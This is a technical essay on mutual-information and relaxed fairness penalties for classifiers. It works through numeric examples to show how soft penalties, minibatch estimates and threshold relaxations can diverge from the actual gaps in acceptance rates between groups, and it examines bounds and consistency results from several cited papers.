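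$$I_{\text{soft}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left[ r_g \ln\frac{r_g}{r} + (1-r_g)\ln\frac{1-r_g}{1-r} \right],$$

and training minimises $L + \lambda I_{\text{soft}}$, where $L$ is the prediction loss and $\lambda$ the penalty weight.

For the eight applicants, the scores average 0.65 in group A, 0.4375 in group B, and 0.54375 overall. The penalty is $h(0.54375) \approx 0.689$ minus the average of $h(0.65)$ and $h(0.4375)$, which is 0.666, giving about 0.023 nats. The penalty for the hard decisions is 0.131 nats.

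The same substitution works for the other criteria. Among those who repay, the soft rates are 0.85 and 0.575, so the equal opportunity penalty is 0.048 nats. For overall accuracy equality, each applicant contributes the probability that the model gave to their true outcome. The group averages are 0.7 and 0.6375, which gives a penalty of 0.002 nats, although the value for hard decisions is zero.

The soft value would be the exact mutual information if the bank drew lots, giving an applicant with a score of 0.45 a 45% chance of a loan. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, stress that real classifiers apply a threshold instead, so a low penalty does not by itself make the final decisions independent of the group.

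### The gradient acts on every group away from the average

To find the gradient, suppose that the score of person $i$ in group $a$ rises slightly. This changes the penalty through the group's rate $r_a$ and through the overall rate $r$. The effect through $r$ is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left[\frac{r_g}{r} - \frac{1-r_g}{1-r}\right] = -\frac{1}{n}(1-1) = 0,$$

because the group rates average to $r$. Only the effect through $r_a$ remains. A rise in $s_i$ raises $r_a$ by $1/n_a$ times as much, and the group's term in the penalty has the weight $n_a/n$, so the group size cancels:

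$$\frac{\partial I_{\text{soft}}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\ln\frac{r_a}{r} - \ln\frac{1-r_a}{1-r}\right] = \frac{\operatorname{logit} r_a - \operatorname{logit} r}{n},$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ is the log-odds.

For the eight applicants, the slope is +0.055 for everyone in group A and −0.053 for everyone in group B. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the penalty pushes all of group A's scores down and all of group B's up, regardless of how close each score is to the threshold.

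A model cannot adjust each score freely, because all scores depend on the same parameters. In logistic regression, the penalty's slope with respect to an input's weight is the sum, over all applicants, of the slope above times $s_i(1-s_i)$ times the input's value. Suppose the three highest-scoring applicants in group A and the group B applicant who scores 0.7 live in the same postcode. The penalty's slope for that postcode's weight is +0.016, so training lowers the weight. The penalty reduces the influence of inputs that stand in for the group, without the developer having to identify them.

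The penalty's slope with respect to the constant $b$ is −0.0069. Raising $b$ narrows the difference between the groups slightly because group B's scores are generally closer to 0.5, where scores respond most to a change in $b$. The prediction loss has a slope of +0.044, so the total slope is $0.044 - 0.0069\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. A training step therefore lowers $b$ if $\lambda$ is below about 6.3 and raises it if $\lambda$ is higher.

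With more than two groups, the penalty affects every group whose soft rate differs from the overall rate, while the largest gap depends only on the highest and lowest rates. Take three groups of equal size with soft rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The slopes of the penalty with respect to these rates are 0.24, 0.09 and −0.33. The middle group is above the overall rate of 0.53, so the penalty pushes its rate down too.

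The penalty also has no kinks. Its slopes shrink smoothly to zero as the rates converge, which makes it less likely that training will overshoot and alternate between two gaps. But this means that the push fades as the groups get closer. For two groups of equal size with similar rates,

$$I_{\text{soft}} \approx \frac{(r_A - r_B)^2}{8\,r(1-r)},$$

so halving the difference cuts the penalty to about a quarter. At exact equality the penalty's slope is zero, while the prediction loss usually still has a slope in some direction that separates the groups. Training with a fixed penalty weight therefore tends to stop at a small difference instead of none.

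The penalty does not measure accuracy. If a model gives everyone the same score, its scores have zero mutual information with any attribute, and only the prediction loss steers training away from such a model.

### The prejudice remover of 2012

*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) introduced an early version of this penalty. An experiment by other researchers on 16,281 records from the Adult data motivated the work. In those records, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 0.19. The gap grew to 0.34 in the predictions of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats its inputs as independent within each class. It was still 0.28 when the classifier did not have sex as an input.

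Kamishima and colleagues used the term "indirect prejudice" for dependence between the prediction and the sensitive attribute. They measured this dependence with mutual information, which they added to the loss of a logistic regression with separate weights for each group.

A group's average score was hard to compute. In principle, it requires summing the scores for every possible combination of inputs, weighted by how common each combination is in the group, and the number of combinations is usually enormous. In preliminary work in 2011, they had instead computed the score of an imaginary person with the group's average inputs, but they reported that this approximated the true value poorly.

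Suppose the model for the eight applicants is a logistic regression with the same weights within each group. The average applicant's log-odds then equal the group's average log-odds, but the conversion from log-odds to scores is nonlinear, so the average applicant's score can differ from the group's average score. The average applicant scores 0.687 in group A and 0.429 in group B, while the true average scores are 0.65 and 0.4375. Using the average applicant's scores gives a penalty of 0.034 nats, about 50% more than the correct 0.023.

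In 2012 they averaged the scores of the actual people in the training data instead. With $p_i(y)$ for the probability that the model gives person $i$ of outcome $y$, and $g_i$ for the person's group, their penalty is

$$R = \sum_{i} \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} p_i(y) \ln \frac{\hat{P}(y \mid g_i)}{\hat{P}(y)},$$

where $\hat{P}(y \mid g_i)$ and $\hat{P}(y)$ are averages of the model's probabilities over the group and over everyone. Adding up the terms for each group shows that $R$ is $n$ times $I_{\text{soft}}$. Since their prediction loss is also a sum over people instead of an average, the penalty weight has the same meaning as $\lambda$ above.

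On the Adult data, ordinary logistic regression predicted high incomes for a larger share of men than of women, a difference of 0.189. Penalty weights of 5, 15 and 30 reduced the difference to 0.143, 0.050 and 0.010, but accuracy also fell as the weight increased.

They also ran the method on 20,000 artificial cases, which makes it possible to see how the penalty changes the weights. Each case has a random number $\varepsilon$ drawn from the standard normal distribution and is assigned to group 0 or group 1 by a coin flip. One input is $\varepsilon$, and the other is $\varepsilon + 1$ in group 1 and $\varepsilon - 1$ in group 0. The true label is positive if the inputs add up to at least zero.

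| Penalty weight | Group | Weight of $\varepsilon$ | Weight of shifted input | Constant | Accepts if $\varepsilon$ is above | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 0 | 1 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.06 | −0.50 | 69% |
| 150 | 0 | 55.3 | −53.0 | −53.6 | 0.26 | 40% |
| 150 | 1 | 56.1 | −54.1 | 53.6 | 0.25 | 40% |

Kamishima and colleagues reported the weights, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The penalty made the acceptance rates almost equal, but the model still relies heavily on the shifted input. It cancels the shift by using a different constant for each group, which it can do only because it receives each person's group as an input. Kamishima and colleagues concluded that the penalty reduces the model's reliance on inputs that depend on the group, because the shifted input's weight is smaller in absolute value. But it is only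 about 4% smaller, and its sign has changed.

The researchers found that the results became unstable with penalty weights above 200, which they attributed to many local minima. The penalty is a convex function of the scores, but the scores are a nonlinear function of the parameters, so the penalty is generally not convex in the parameters. They also noted that the method could not directly handle a sensitive attribute that is continuous or has very many values.

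### Counting within minibatches

Monnier and colleagues generalised the prejudice remover to their template and to neural networks. At each training step, MIFair estimates the joint distribution of group and benefit from the people in the current minibatch $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\tilde{P}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbf{1}[g_i = g]\; p_i(b),$$

where $p_i(b)$ is the model's probability that person $i$ has benefit $b$. Each person adds a fraction to several cells of a table instead of a whole count to one. For example, if a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for blond, brown and black hair, it adds these amounts to the three cells for that person's group. The row and column sums give the distributions of group and benefit, and all three go into the mutual information formula. For a yes-or-no decision, the result is $I_{\text{soft}}$ on the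 minibatch.

Counting takes little compute and avoids training a second neural network to estimate the mutual information, but each minibatch must contain enough people from every subgroup. Unlike cross-entropy, the penalty is also not an average over people, so its average over minibatches can differ from its value on the full data. Suppose training splits the eight applicants into two minibatches, one with the scores 0.3 and 0.6 from group A and 0.45 and 0.7 from group B, and the other with the remaining four. The penalties are 0.008 and 0.165, which average to 0.086, nearly four times the full-data value of 0.023. If every minibatch has the same group proportions as the full data, the average over minibatches is never below the full-data value, because mutual information is convex in the rates. With small minibatches, the penalty can therefore reflect differences that arise by chance.

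On the Adult data, Monnier and colleagues avoided this by using all 33,916 training records as a single batch, for up to 500 steps. They combined sex, race and relationship status, each with two values, into eight subgroups, the smallest of which made up about 2% of the data.

They tried ten penalty weights for each criterion. To bring every pair of subgroups within 0.2 of each other, they needed a weight of at least about 0.16 for demographic parity and about 13 for equal opportunity. For overall accuracy equality, every pair was already within 0.2 without a penalty. They tested weights ten times larger for this criterion than for the others because the mutual information was smaller. A weight that suits one criterion may be far too small for another.

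They also trained an image model on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces, to predict hair colour as one of three classes. The sensitive attributes were the dataset's labels for sex and for whether a person is chubby, which the model had to infer from the image. The strongest penalty reduced the mutual information by 96%.

### Smoothing and dropout

Incremona and colleagues start from the same soft penalty and add two refinements, which they intend to make it more robust to sparse data and overconfident models. They write the objective as

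$$(1-\alpha)\,L + \alpha\, I,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to a penalty weight of $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 1 and 0.8 to a weight of 4. They tested values only up to 0.8, because higher ones tend to produce models that ignore the true label.

Their starting point is the Bernoulli relaxation, which treats the decision as a random draw that comes out as yes with probability equal to the score. No actual drawing is necessary, since the formula needs only the probabilities, so the relaxation adds no random noise to the gradient. They write a group's rate as a sum over all combinations of inputs $x$:

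$$\hat{P}(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g) = \sum_x s(x)\, \hat{P}(x \mid g),$$

where $\hat{P}(x \mid g)$ is the share of the group with those inputs. On the full training data this is the average score in the group, exactly as in the prejudice remover.

The next step, kernel smoothing, changes the shares. When there are many inputs, most combinations occur once or never. Incremona and colleagues therefore let each record also count, with a smaller weight, towards similar combinations:

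$$\tilde{n}(x,g) = \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, \mathbf{1}[g_i = g].$$

The kernel $K$ falls as the distance between $x$ and $x_i$ grows. This distance can be the number of inputs on which two records differ. They used an exponential kernel of scale 1, which gives a record a weight of 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2. To save time, they included only the eight nearest neighbours of each combination. They computed these weighted counts once, before training, from the full training set. Each minibatch therefore supplies only the model's predictions, whereas MIFair recounts the groups in every minibatch.

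Smoothing in effect credits part of a person's score to other groups. If a combination of inputs has one exact match, from group A, and one neighbour at distance 1, from group B, then 73% of its weight goes to group A and 27% to group B. This makes the estimated group rates more similar. If the kernel is so wide that all records count equally everywhere, every group has the same estimated rate and the penalty is zero for any model. The kernel's width therefore affects both how strongly the penalty acts and how stable it is.

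The formula adds up the combinations of inputs before it takes the logarithm, and the sum for each group is an average of scores. The logarithms are therefore defined as long as every group has members and no score is exactly 0 or 1. Incremona and colleagues argue that without smoothing, rare combinations make the estimates noisy and can leave logarithms undefined. Because of this averaging, however, rare combinations are less of a problem than small groups, which the smoothing does not directly address.

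The last step deals with overconfidence. Neural networks often give scores too close to 0 or 1, which distorts a penalty based on scores. Incremona and colleagues use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. They run the network ten times on each minibatch, switching off each parameter with probability 0.2 in each run. The penalty is the average of the smoothed mutual information over the ten runs. The prediction loss comes from a separate run with nothing switched off.

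Averaging the ten mutual information values is stricter than averaging the ten sets of scores first. Suppose one run gives two equally large groups soft rates of 0.7 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The averaged scores give both groups a rate of 0.6, so their mutual information is zero, but each run has 0.021 nats, so the penalty is 0.021 nats. By the same convexity as before, the penalty can never be lower than the value for the averaged scores. Incremona and colleagues call it conservative for this reason, though the guarantee does not cover the decisions after thresholding.

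The penalty makes each training step take up to eleven times as long, because the step needs ten dropout runs as well as the ordinary run. Dropout also stays on after training, so the finished model averages the scores from several runs for each applicant before applying the threshold.

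## If the penalty is low, are the final yes-or-no decisions fair?

A low penalty does not guarantee fair decisions. The penalty is computed from soft scores and depends on each group's average score, but a group's acceptance rate depends on how many of its members reach the threshold. The penalty can therefore be close to zero when one group receives every yes, and large when all groups receive the same decisions.

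### Two cases in which scores and decisions disagree

Suppose two groups are the same size and the decision threshold is 0.5. Everyone in group A scores 0.49 and everyone in group B scores 0.51. The classifier rejects all of A and accepts all of B, so the gap in acceptance rates is 1, the largest possible, and the mutual information between group and decision is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. But the soft rates are only 0.02 apart, and the soft mutual information is about 0.0002 nats. A developer who watched only the penalty would think training had succeeded.

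In the second case, everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.99. The classifier accepts everybody, so the gap and the mutual information for hard decisions are both zero. The soft rates differ by 0.48, and the soft mutual information is

$$h(0.75) - \tfrac12\big[h(0.51) + h(0.99)\big] = 0.562 - 0.374 = 0.188 \text{ nats}.$$

This would be a real disparity if the bank also used the scores to set interest rates, but if it uses them only to say yes or no, the penalty penalises the model for a difference that affects nobody.

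Real models are less extreme, but a strong penalty can push a model towards the first case. The model can bring the groups' average scores together by giving everyone similar scores. If those scores lie near the threshold, tiny differences determine who gets a loan. Incremona and colleagues warn that their penalty is too weak when one group has more of its members near the threshold than another.

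The penalty also doesn't depend on the threshold. For the eight applicants, it stays at 0.023 nats even when lowering the threshold to 0.35 closes the gap.

### The soft value is not a lower bound on the hard one

Incremona and colleagues state that the relaxed mutual information never exceeds the value for hard decisions. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that if $V$ depends on the group $G$ only through $U$, then $V$ contains no more information about $G$ than $U$ does, or $I(V;G) \le I(U;G)$. They describe the relaxed label as the hard decision with random noise added, which would make the theorem apply with the hard decision as $U$ and the relaxed label as $V$.

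The second case contradicts the statement, because the mutual information with the group is 0.188 nats for the relaxed label and 0 for the hard decision. The relaxed label is drawn at random, with the score as the probability of a yes, and the hard decision does not determine the score. Everyone in the second case has the same hard decision, but the probability of a relaxed yes is 0.51 in group A and 0.99 in group B. The eight applicants are another counterexample if the threshold is 0.35. The theorem does imply that neither value can exceed the mutual information between the group and the score, since the relaxed label and the hard decision both depend on the group only through the score.

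Incremona and colleagues also limit the error in the other direction:

$$I_{\text{hard}} - I_{\text{soft}} \le \max_i h(s_i),$$

where $h(s_i)$ is the entropy of person $i$'s score. This is correct at a threshold of 0.5, and the first case reaches the limit exactly. It can fail at other thresholds. If group A scores 0.05, group B scores 0.15 and the threshold is 0.1, the difference is 0.679 nats but the larger entropy is only 0.423.

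Even at a threshold of 0.5, the limit is rarely useful, because a single score near 0.5 raises it to about 0.693 nats, the maximum for any yes-or-no decision. A limit based on an average is less sensitive to any one score. Let $e$ be the average distance from each score to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. At the same threshold, the relaxed label differs from the hard decision in a share $e$ of cases, so the hard value exceeds the soft one by at most $h(e)$. For an average distance of 0.01, that is 0.056 nats.

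In discussing dropout, Incremona and colleagues write that the penalty may overestimate dependence but never underestimates it. The first case contradicts this too. If every dropout run gives scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the penalty is 0.0002 nats but the value for the decisions is 0.693 nats. The two statements are also hard to reconcile, since a penalty that is never too high or too low would have to be exact.

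They compared the two values in an experiment, using test data from their synthetic dataset and a small neural network trained with 70% of the weight on the fairness term. They sorted the test cases into six bins by the entropy of the score and estimated both values in each bin. Where the model was confident, the soft value was typically less than 2% below the hard one. The gap was well under 10% in the intermediate bins and about 20 to 25% where the model was least certain.

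This comparison was very unlikely to find an overestimate. In the second case, group A's scores are uncertain and group B's are confident, so the groups would fall into different bins, and a bin with only one group has zero mutual information of either kind. Also, every score within a narrow bin is close to either $q$ or $1-q$ for some $q$. The relaxed label is then the hard decision with a fixed amount of noise added, so the data-processing inequality applies here.

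The reported shortfalls are also smaller than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose every score in a bin is 0.4 or 0.6, and the groups' acceptance rates are 0.55 and 0.45. The soft rates are then 0.51 and 0.49, and the mutual information drops from 0.0050 to 0.0002 nats, a loss of 96%. For a loss of only 20 to 25%, the scores would have to be around 0.06 and 0.94. Either the least certain bin still contained mostly confident scores, or Incremona and colleagues estimated the values in each bin differently.

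### Other replacements for the threshold

Using the score in place of the decision is one of many relaxations. A developer replaces the step from 0 to 1 at the threshold with a function $\phi(t)$, where $t$ is how far a person's score is above the threshold, and compares the groups' averages of $\phi$. The choice of function matters greatly. Suppose the four members of group A have log-odds of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the four members of group B have −1, −1, −1 and 3. With a threshold of zero, the classifier accepts 75% of A and 25% of B.

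| Replacement for the step | Difference between group averages |
|---|---|
| linear, $t$ | 0 |
| $\max(t, 0)$ | 0 |
| sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-t})$ | 0.12 |
| $\tanh(\max(0,t))$ | 0.32 |
| steeper sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-5t})$ | 0.49 |
| the step itself | 0.50 |

The linear version is a common choice because it is convex for linear models. Khatti and colleagues show that it is proportional to the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the model's output. In the table, it misses the gap entirely because one very low score in group A offsets three moderately high ones.

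*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that this problem is general. A model can satisfy many of the relaxed constraints then in use and still be "surprisingly unfair". The paper proposed a strongly convex training problem with a guarantee on the fairness of the result. Its algorithm, SearchFair, varies the penalty weight instead of forcing the relaxed gap to zero. If the penalised loss is convex, the true gap changes continuously with the weight, so if the model favours group A at one weight and group B at another, some weight between them gives a gap of zero. SearchFair searches for that weight by repeatedly halving the interval.

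*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) plotted the true gap and several relaxations of it for a family of linear classifiers on a toy dataset. The plots of the linear relaxation and a convex-concave one differed visibly from the plot of the true gap. The paper proposed the $\tanh$ function, with an adjustable scale, as a closer match.

*Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (Bendekgey and Sudderth, 2021) shows that SearchFair's two weights do not always exist, because training with an unbounded relaxation can break down first. The penalty is the signed difference between the favoured group and the other, which can become negative. Consider an input that is never negative and has a higher average in the favoured group. Lowering this input's weight by one unit reduces the linear relaxation by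 $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages. It raises the cross-entropy by at most $m$, the input's average over all records when those with negative labels count as zero. If the penalty weight exceeds $m/d$, the total loss therefore falls without limit as the input's weight goes to minus infinity.

On the Adult income data, this happened at a penalty weight of about 0.066, because of an indicator for work in protective services that applies to only 4% of people. In a synthetic example, Bendekgey and Sudderth added a single extreme record, which lowered the accuracy of the model trained with the linear relaxation from 0.74 to 0.53 at the same gap of 0.03. The record did not affect a model trained without a fairness term. A mutual-information penalty cannot decrease without limit in this way because it is never negative.

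They also constructed a relaxation that is never smaller than the true gap. The gap equals the share of group $a$ that the classifier accepts plus the share of group $b$ that it rejects, minus 1. Replacing both shares with larger, smooth quantities gives

$$r_a - r_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in a} \frac{-\ln(1-s_i)}{\ln 2} + \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} \frac{-\ln s_i}{\ln 2} - 1 .$$

In the first case, with group B as $a$, the limit on the right-hand side is 1.06, which is consistent with the gap of 1. In the second, the limit is 6.6, although the gap is 0. When the two groups have identical scores, the limit is always at least 1, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. A developer could use this limit to certify a small gap only if the model's scores strongly favoured group $b$. Bendekgey and Sudderth instead recommend raising the penalty weight while measuring the true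 gap, and stopping once the gap is small enough.

### Sharper relaxations bring the two closer

A steep, bounded relaxation allows a more useful guarantee. Khatti and colleagues state that if every value of $\phi$ is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, and the groups' averages of $\phi$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then the gap in decisions is at most $\varepsilon + \gamma$. They adapted this theorem from *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), by Wei Yao and others.

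The first case shows that the stated limit is too low. With $\gamma = 0.49$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ it would be 0.51, but the gap is 1. The proof stretches $\phi$ from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 and does not double $\gamma$ to match. The corrected limit is $\varepsilon + 2\gamma$, and a direct argument gives a slightly better one. Everyone whom the classifier accepts has a value of at least $1-\gamma$, so the average in group $a$ is at least $(1-\gamma)r_a$. Everyone whom it rejects has a value of at most $\gamma$, so the average in group $b$ is at most $r_b + \gamma(1-r_b)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

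$$r_a - r_b \le \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is exactly 1 in the first case. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 from a soft gap of 0.02, $\gamma$ can be no larger than about 0.029, so nobody's value may lie between 0.029 and 0.971.

A single person with an uncertain prediction is enough to undermine this guarantee. A developer can instead bound the true gap by measuring the average distance between $\phi$ and the actual decision in each group, then adding both averages to the soft gap. For the eight applicants, with the score as $\phi$, the bound is 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.34 = 0.80, compared with a true gap of 0.5.

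Few models give such confident scores, but the penalty can use a steeper function of the scores. The table below shows the mutual information for the two cases after applying $\phi = 1/(1+e^{-k(s-0.5)})$ to each score.

| Value used in the penalty | First case: gap | First case: nats | Second case: gap | Second case: nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score itself | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.48 | 0.188 |
| sigmoid, $k=50$ | 0.24 | 0.030 | 0.38 | 0.153 |
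| sigmoid, $k=500$ | 0.99 | 0.653 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| hard decision | 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Khatti and colleagues tested the effect of the function's steepness using the Adult data and a dataset of law students. They constrained the relaxed rates so that the lower group rate was at least a set fraction of the higher one, as in the four-fifths rule. With an ordinary sigmoid, the actual decisions fell far short of the required fraction. A smoothed step, which rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then levels off, came much closer. When they made both functions 50 times steeper, the achieved fractions closely matched the required ones. These results are for the training data, but the test results were similar.

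The ordinary sigmoid did badly partly because of its scale. Khatti and colleagues apply it to the model's output minus the threshold. If the output is a probability and the threshold is 0.5, the sigmoid's value stays between 0.378 and 0.622. The ratio of two group averages is then never below about 0.61, so even a model that rejects everyone in one group meets a requirement that the ratio be at least 0.6.

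When $\phi$ is steep, only people with scores near the threshold have much influence on the penalty's gradient. At $k = 50$, the slope of $\phi$ is 12.5 at the threshold, 0.33 for a score 0.1 away and 0.002 for a score 0.2 away. As $k$ grows, the gradient vanishes for almost everyone, as it does for the step function. However, Khatti and colleagues did not find that steeper functions made training harder with their algorithm, which used the full dataset at each training step in the main experiments.

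It is safer to sharpen the penalty than to push the scores towards 0 or 1. If 60% of applicants with certain characteristics repay, scoring them 0.99 would bring the penalty closer to the decision but overstate their chance of repaying. Overconfidence therefore has mixed effects. It brings the soft mutual information closer to the hard one, although Incremona and colleagues treat it as a distortion of the penalty.

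### When does the surrogate lead to the right decisions?

The limits above apply to any model, however it was trained. Statisticians also ask whether minimising a surrogate leads to the same decisions as minimising the original objective, given unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model. If it does, the surrogate is called Fisher consistent. Cross-entropy is Fisher consistent for the share of wrong decisions.

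Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, extended the idea to fairness penalties, for two groups and for demographic parity or equal opportunity. With equal costs for both kinds of error, their objective for demographic parity is, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac12 P(\hat{Y} \ne Y) + \lambda\,\pi(1-\pi)(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\pi$ is group 1's share of the population. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that a person with inputs $x$ repays, and $q(x)$ the probability that they belong to group 1. The best rule accepts the person if

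$$p(x) > \tfrac12 + \lambda\,(q(x) - \pi).$$

It sets a higher bar for people whose inputs suggest that they belong to group 1.

If we replace the error with cross-entropy and the gap with the linear relaxation, the best score for a person with inputs $x$ is $p(x) - \lambda(q(x)-\pi)$. Comparing this score with 0.5 gives the same rule, so the linear relaxation is Fisher consistent here, even though it can miss a gap completely. Both can hold because Song and colleagues' result applies to the penalised total at a given weight and does not imply that the gap is small when the relaxation is zero.

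The result holds only while the best score stays between 0 and 1 for everyone. Suppose half the population belongs to group 1, and some applicants have a 30% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of belonging to that group. Their best score is $0.3 - 0.4\lambda$, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ must be below 0.75. Above that, the surrogate has no minimum and training drives these applicants' log-odds towards minus infinity, much as in Bendekgey and Sudderth's examples.

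For other pairs of functions, Song and colleagues give conditions on the slopes at the decision boundary, assuming that the functions are convex and the combined loss is strictly convex. For demographic parity, two of the conditions resemble the usual ones for accuracy. The third, which is new, requires the slopes for positive and negative cases in the prediction loss to differ by the same amount as the slopes for the two groups in the fairness term. With cross-entropy and a linear fairness term, doubling the fairness term breaks this condition, but it has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so a developer who chooses $\lambda$ by trial and error would not notice.

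Nearly minimising the surrogate also limits how far the original objective can be from its minimum. In the linear example, if the surrogate is within $\delta$ of its minimum, the original objective is within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of its own. Bringing the surrogate within 0.0002 of its minimum therefore guarantees that the original objective is within 0.01 of its minimum.

In simulations with 20,000 cases, the excess in the original objective was smallest at the settings that satisfied the conditions and rose steeply once the penalty weight exceeded 1.18, the highest valid value. Song and colleagues had to bound the inputs because otherwise no positive weight would have been valid. An exponential prediction loss avoids this restriction.

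The objective also contains a signed gap, so raising the weight keeps moving the gap in the same direction after the groups have reached equality. Song and colleagues used 150,000 credit records to compare people under 25 with everyone else. The equal-opportunity gap was 0.127 without a penalty, then shrank and grew again as they raised the weight.

These theorems do not cover mutual information, which is not an average of separate terms for each person. But the same kind of calculation is possible for a fully flexible model that receives the group as an input. Setting the slope of $L + \lambda I_{\text{soft}}$ with respect to each score to zero shows that the model accepts a member of group $a$ if

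$$p(x) > \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\big(\operatorname{logit} r_a - \operatorname{logit} r\big),$$

where $r_a$ and $r$ are the soft rates at the end of training. If these are 0.65 for group A, 0.4375 for group B and 0.54375 overall, a penalty weight of 1 gives cut-offs of 0.61 and 0.39. The penalty therefore makes decisions more favourable to the group with lower scores. How far it goes depends on the difference in average scores, so the acceptance rates may still differ, or the penalty may overshoot and reverse the gap.

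### Counting the decisions and moving the threshold

A developer can avoid relying on these approximations by applying the threshold to a separate dataset and counting the decisions for each group. For this reason, Shi and colleagues, who also train with a penalty on average scores, use the thresholded decisions to evaluate demographic parity separately. Bendekgey and Sudderth recommend also using the count to help choose the penalty weight.

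If the gap is too large, moving the threshold may reduce it enough. A threshold of 0.35 works for the eight applicants, though the bank then makes six loans instead of four. Algorithms can also set a separate threshold for each group, which allows finer control but requires knowing each applicant's group. A bank could instead approve applicants at random, using each applicant's score as the probability of approval. The expected gap in the first case would then shrink from 1 to 0.02, but two applicants with the same score could get different answers.

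Changing the threshold can also widen a small gap. A steep relaxation centred on 0.5 keeps the gap small at 0.5, but the gap may be quite different if the bank later tightens lending by raising the threshold to 0.6. In the first case, the gap is 0 at a threshold of 0.48, 1 at 0.5 and 0 again at 0.52. Computing the gap at several thresholds around the chosen one reveals this instability and takes no extra training.

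## Can mutual information be low while one group is treated much worse?

Yes, it can be low if the group is small. Mutual information is an average over people, so a group that makes up 1% of the population has little influence on it, however badly the classifier treats its members. The largest gap between groups does not depend on their sizes. To isolate this difference, suppose that an auditor computes both measures from the same hard decisions about an entire population, so that soft scores and sampling noise affect neither measure.

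### How large a gap a given value allows

Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population, $r_g$ its acceptance rate and $r$ the overall rate. Mutual information is then a weighted average over the groups,

$$I = \sum_g p_g\, D(r_g \,\|\, r), \qquad D(a \,\|\, b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

where $D$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a group's rate is from the overall rate. Pinsker's inequality sets a lower limit on the divergence, $D(a \,\|\, b) \ge 2(a-b)^2$. Dropping every group except $i$ and $j$ gives

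$$I \ge 2p_i(r_i - r)^2 + 2p_j(r_j - r)^2 \ge \frac{2p_ip_j}{p_i+p_j}(r_i - r_j)^2 .$$

The last step replaces $r$ with the value that makes the middle expression smallest, which is the weighted average of $r_i$ and $r_j$. Rearranging gives a limit on the gap:

$$(r_i - r_j)^2 \le I\,\frac{p_i+p_j}{2p_ip_j}.$$

The table applies this limit to a population of two groups.

| Share of the smaller group | Largest gap allowed at 0.001 nats | Mutual information that guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 |
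|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.00125 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.00045 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.00005 |

Dividing the population into more groups also loosens the limit on the gap. With $k$ groups of equal size, the limit is $\sqrt{kI}$, so 40 equal subgroups can have a gap of 0.2 when the mutual information is 0.001 nats.

The limit is close to the true gap when acceptance rates are near one half, but well above it when acceptances are rare. If half the population has an acceptance rate of 2% and the other half 1%, the mutual information is 0.00086 nats. The limit is then 0.042, about four times the true gap of 0.01.

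Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved a bound of this kind for representations, the internal features a later classifier uses to make its decisions. Researchers had often justified mutual-information penalties with the data-processing inequality. Gupta and colleagues point out that this inequality guarantees only that the later classifier cannot add information about the group, which by itself implies nothing about acceptance rates.

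Their two-group bound allows gaps about twice as large as those in the table, because one step of the proof limits the gap to the total absolute difference between the two groups' distributions, when the gap is at most half of that. Their bound for more than two groups is much weaker, because it limits the gap to roughly $\sqrt{2I}$ divided by the smaller group's share. For a group with a 1% share and mutual information of 0.001 nats, this bound is 4.5, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1.

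Other measures of dependence have the same weakness. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) penalises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares how similar people's features are with whether they belong to the same group. The paper proves a limit on the largest difference between groups' average outputs, but the limit includes a factor of up to $\sqrt{2}$ divided by the smallest group's share of the population. This factor is at most 2.8 for two equal groups, but can reach 141 if one group's share is 1%.

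### The same gap at different group sizes

Suppose a bank accepts 50% of one group and 30% of another. If the groups are the same size, the mutual information between group and decision is 0.021 nats. If the group with the 30% rate is only 1% of the population, the mutual information is 0.0008 nats, about 26 times lower, although the gap in acceptance rates is still 20 percentage points. The linear version of HSIC used in the *FairSplit* theorem falls by a factor of about 640, because it weights each group by the square of its share.

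Mutual information is modest even when a small group is completely excluded. If the bank refuses everyone in the 1% group and accepts everyone else, the mutual information is 0.056 nats, about the same as for two equal-sized groups with acceptance rates of one third and two thirds.

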